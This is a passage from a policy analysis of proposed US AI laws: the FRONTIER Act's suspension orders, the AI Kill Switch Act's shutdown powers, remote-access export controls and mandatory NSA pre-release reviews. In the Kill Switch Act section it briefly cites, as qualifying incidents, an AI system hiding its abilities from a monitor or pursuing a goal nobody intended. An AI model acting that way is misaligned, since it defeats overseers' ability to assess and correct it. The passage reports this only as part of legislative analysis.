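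The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people in places where the share of earlier tornado warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They allowed for other influences on casualties, such as the tornado's strength, but did not observe whether individual people had ignored a warning.

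A survey by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter is more reassuring. In 1996 many people on the South Carolina coast evacuated for a hurricane that struck elsewhere, and they faced another evacuation order within two months. The survey found that the earlier false alarm had little effect on residents' decisions. One mistaken warning about a familiar danger may do little harm, though a long series does more.

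Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect in a 2015 experiment in which volunteers decided whether to treat roads against ice. More false alarms made people somewhat less likely to follow the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing improved their trust and decisions, and helped more than a modest cut in false alarms. This supports giving the public honest odds, which officials failed to do with swine flu in 1976.

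None of these studies concerns regulation, and a company that faces criminal penalties will obey an order even if it thinks the last one was unwarranted. False alarms about AI would do more damage to voluntary cooperation and to legislators' willingness to pass a law, so they would harm a government that relies on agreements more than one that relies on statutes.

### The FRONTIER Act

Several bills before the US Congress in late 2026 would replace improvised powers with powers set out in law. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its developer only uses it internally. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute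 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

An order would go through these stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets a chance to respond first, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
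3. The secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs written findings and lapses after 90 days.
4. The secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on current facts.

Under the bill, every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would get a copy within three days. The June letter lacked these features. But the secretary could renew an order any number of times without a vote in Congress. To renew after about four and a half months, Ackerman would require 70% of legislators to agree, while the bill would require another finding by the official who issued the order.

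The bill also allows courts to review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final one replaces it. A provisional order as short as the June controls would again end before a judge could decide whether the evidence supported it.

Section 8 of the bill would set the only procedure by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export law when that procedure was inconvenient, though they might avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign military would obtain the model. The bill would also create the kind of constituency Patashnik describes. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to retain government-licensed independent verifiers, and a verifier that found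 an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it looks like a mistake to let officials raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, but no committee is known to have voted on it. Lau and colleagues report that the version Trahan outlined on 19 November would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She had not yet published the text of that version.

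### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in the same week. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

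The FRONTIER Act would let officials act before any harm occurs, while Lieu's bill requires an incident first. Some qualifying incidents need not hurt anyone, such as a system hiding its abilities from a monitor or pursuing a goal nobody intended, so a secretary could act on a warning sign. The company could appeal to the department and then to a court, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order.

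The bill might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, the incident its sponsors were responding to. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others, but the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out. Rep. Lieu's office also accepts that the bill would not affect models whose weights anyone can download.

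If Congress passed both bills as written, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure exclusive unless another law expressly referred to it, and the Kill Switch Act does not. A developer could then argue that a shutdown order based on a continuing catastrophic danger was unenforceable.

In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, and will join the House Democratic leadership that month.

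### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act has got furthest. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would let the Commerce Department extend export controls to people who use controlled American goods, software or technology over the internet, if that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The law firm Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* describes an earlier version that the House passed in September 2024, so wide support has not been enough to get the bill through the Senate.

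Its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. Dave McCormick, the Republican sponsor of the Senate version, said that under existing law the Bureau of Industry and Security "has no authority to require a license" in such cases (Sen. McCormick's office, 2025). One senator's statement would not bind a judge, but it adds to the doubts about the June letter.

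Even if the bill became law, it might not settle a dispute like the one over Fable. It extends existing controls, and the control on model weights ended in November, so the department would probably have to restore some control on models first. The Senate version is also narrower, and its definition of cloud infrastructure might not cover a subscription to a chatbot. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, recommends widening that definition.

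Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's November rule serves as a partial substitute. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule limits the computing power Chinese companies can rent by controlling chip sales, which existing law plainly covers.

New chip controls could become law before the end of the year as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, names three bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to it. They include the AI OVERWATCH Act but not the Remote Access Security Act. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them, so Congress might still close part of the remote access gap.

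### Prospects in the new Congress

A later bill would make the voluntary reviews in Trump's June executive order compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a covered model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, as American drug companies could until 1962 when their regulator missed its own. The rule protects companies from endless delay, but it is safe only if the agency has enough staff to finish on time.

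Bills that have not become law by 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. With only those seats, they would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a Trump veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The FRONTIER Act would need either those votes or Trump's signature, and it would limit his own freedom to act.
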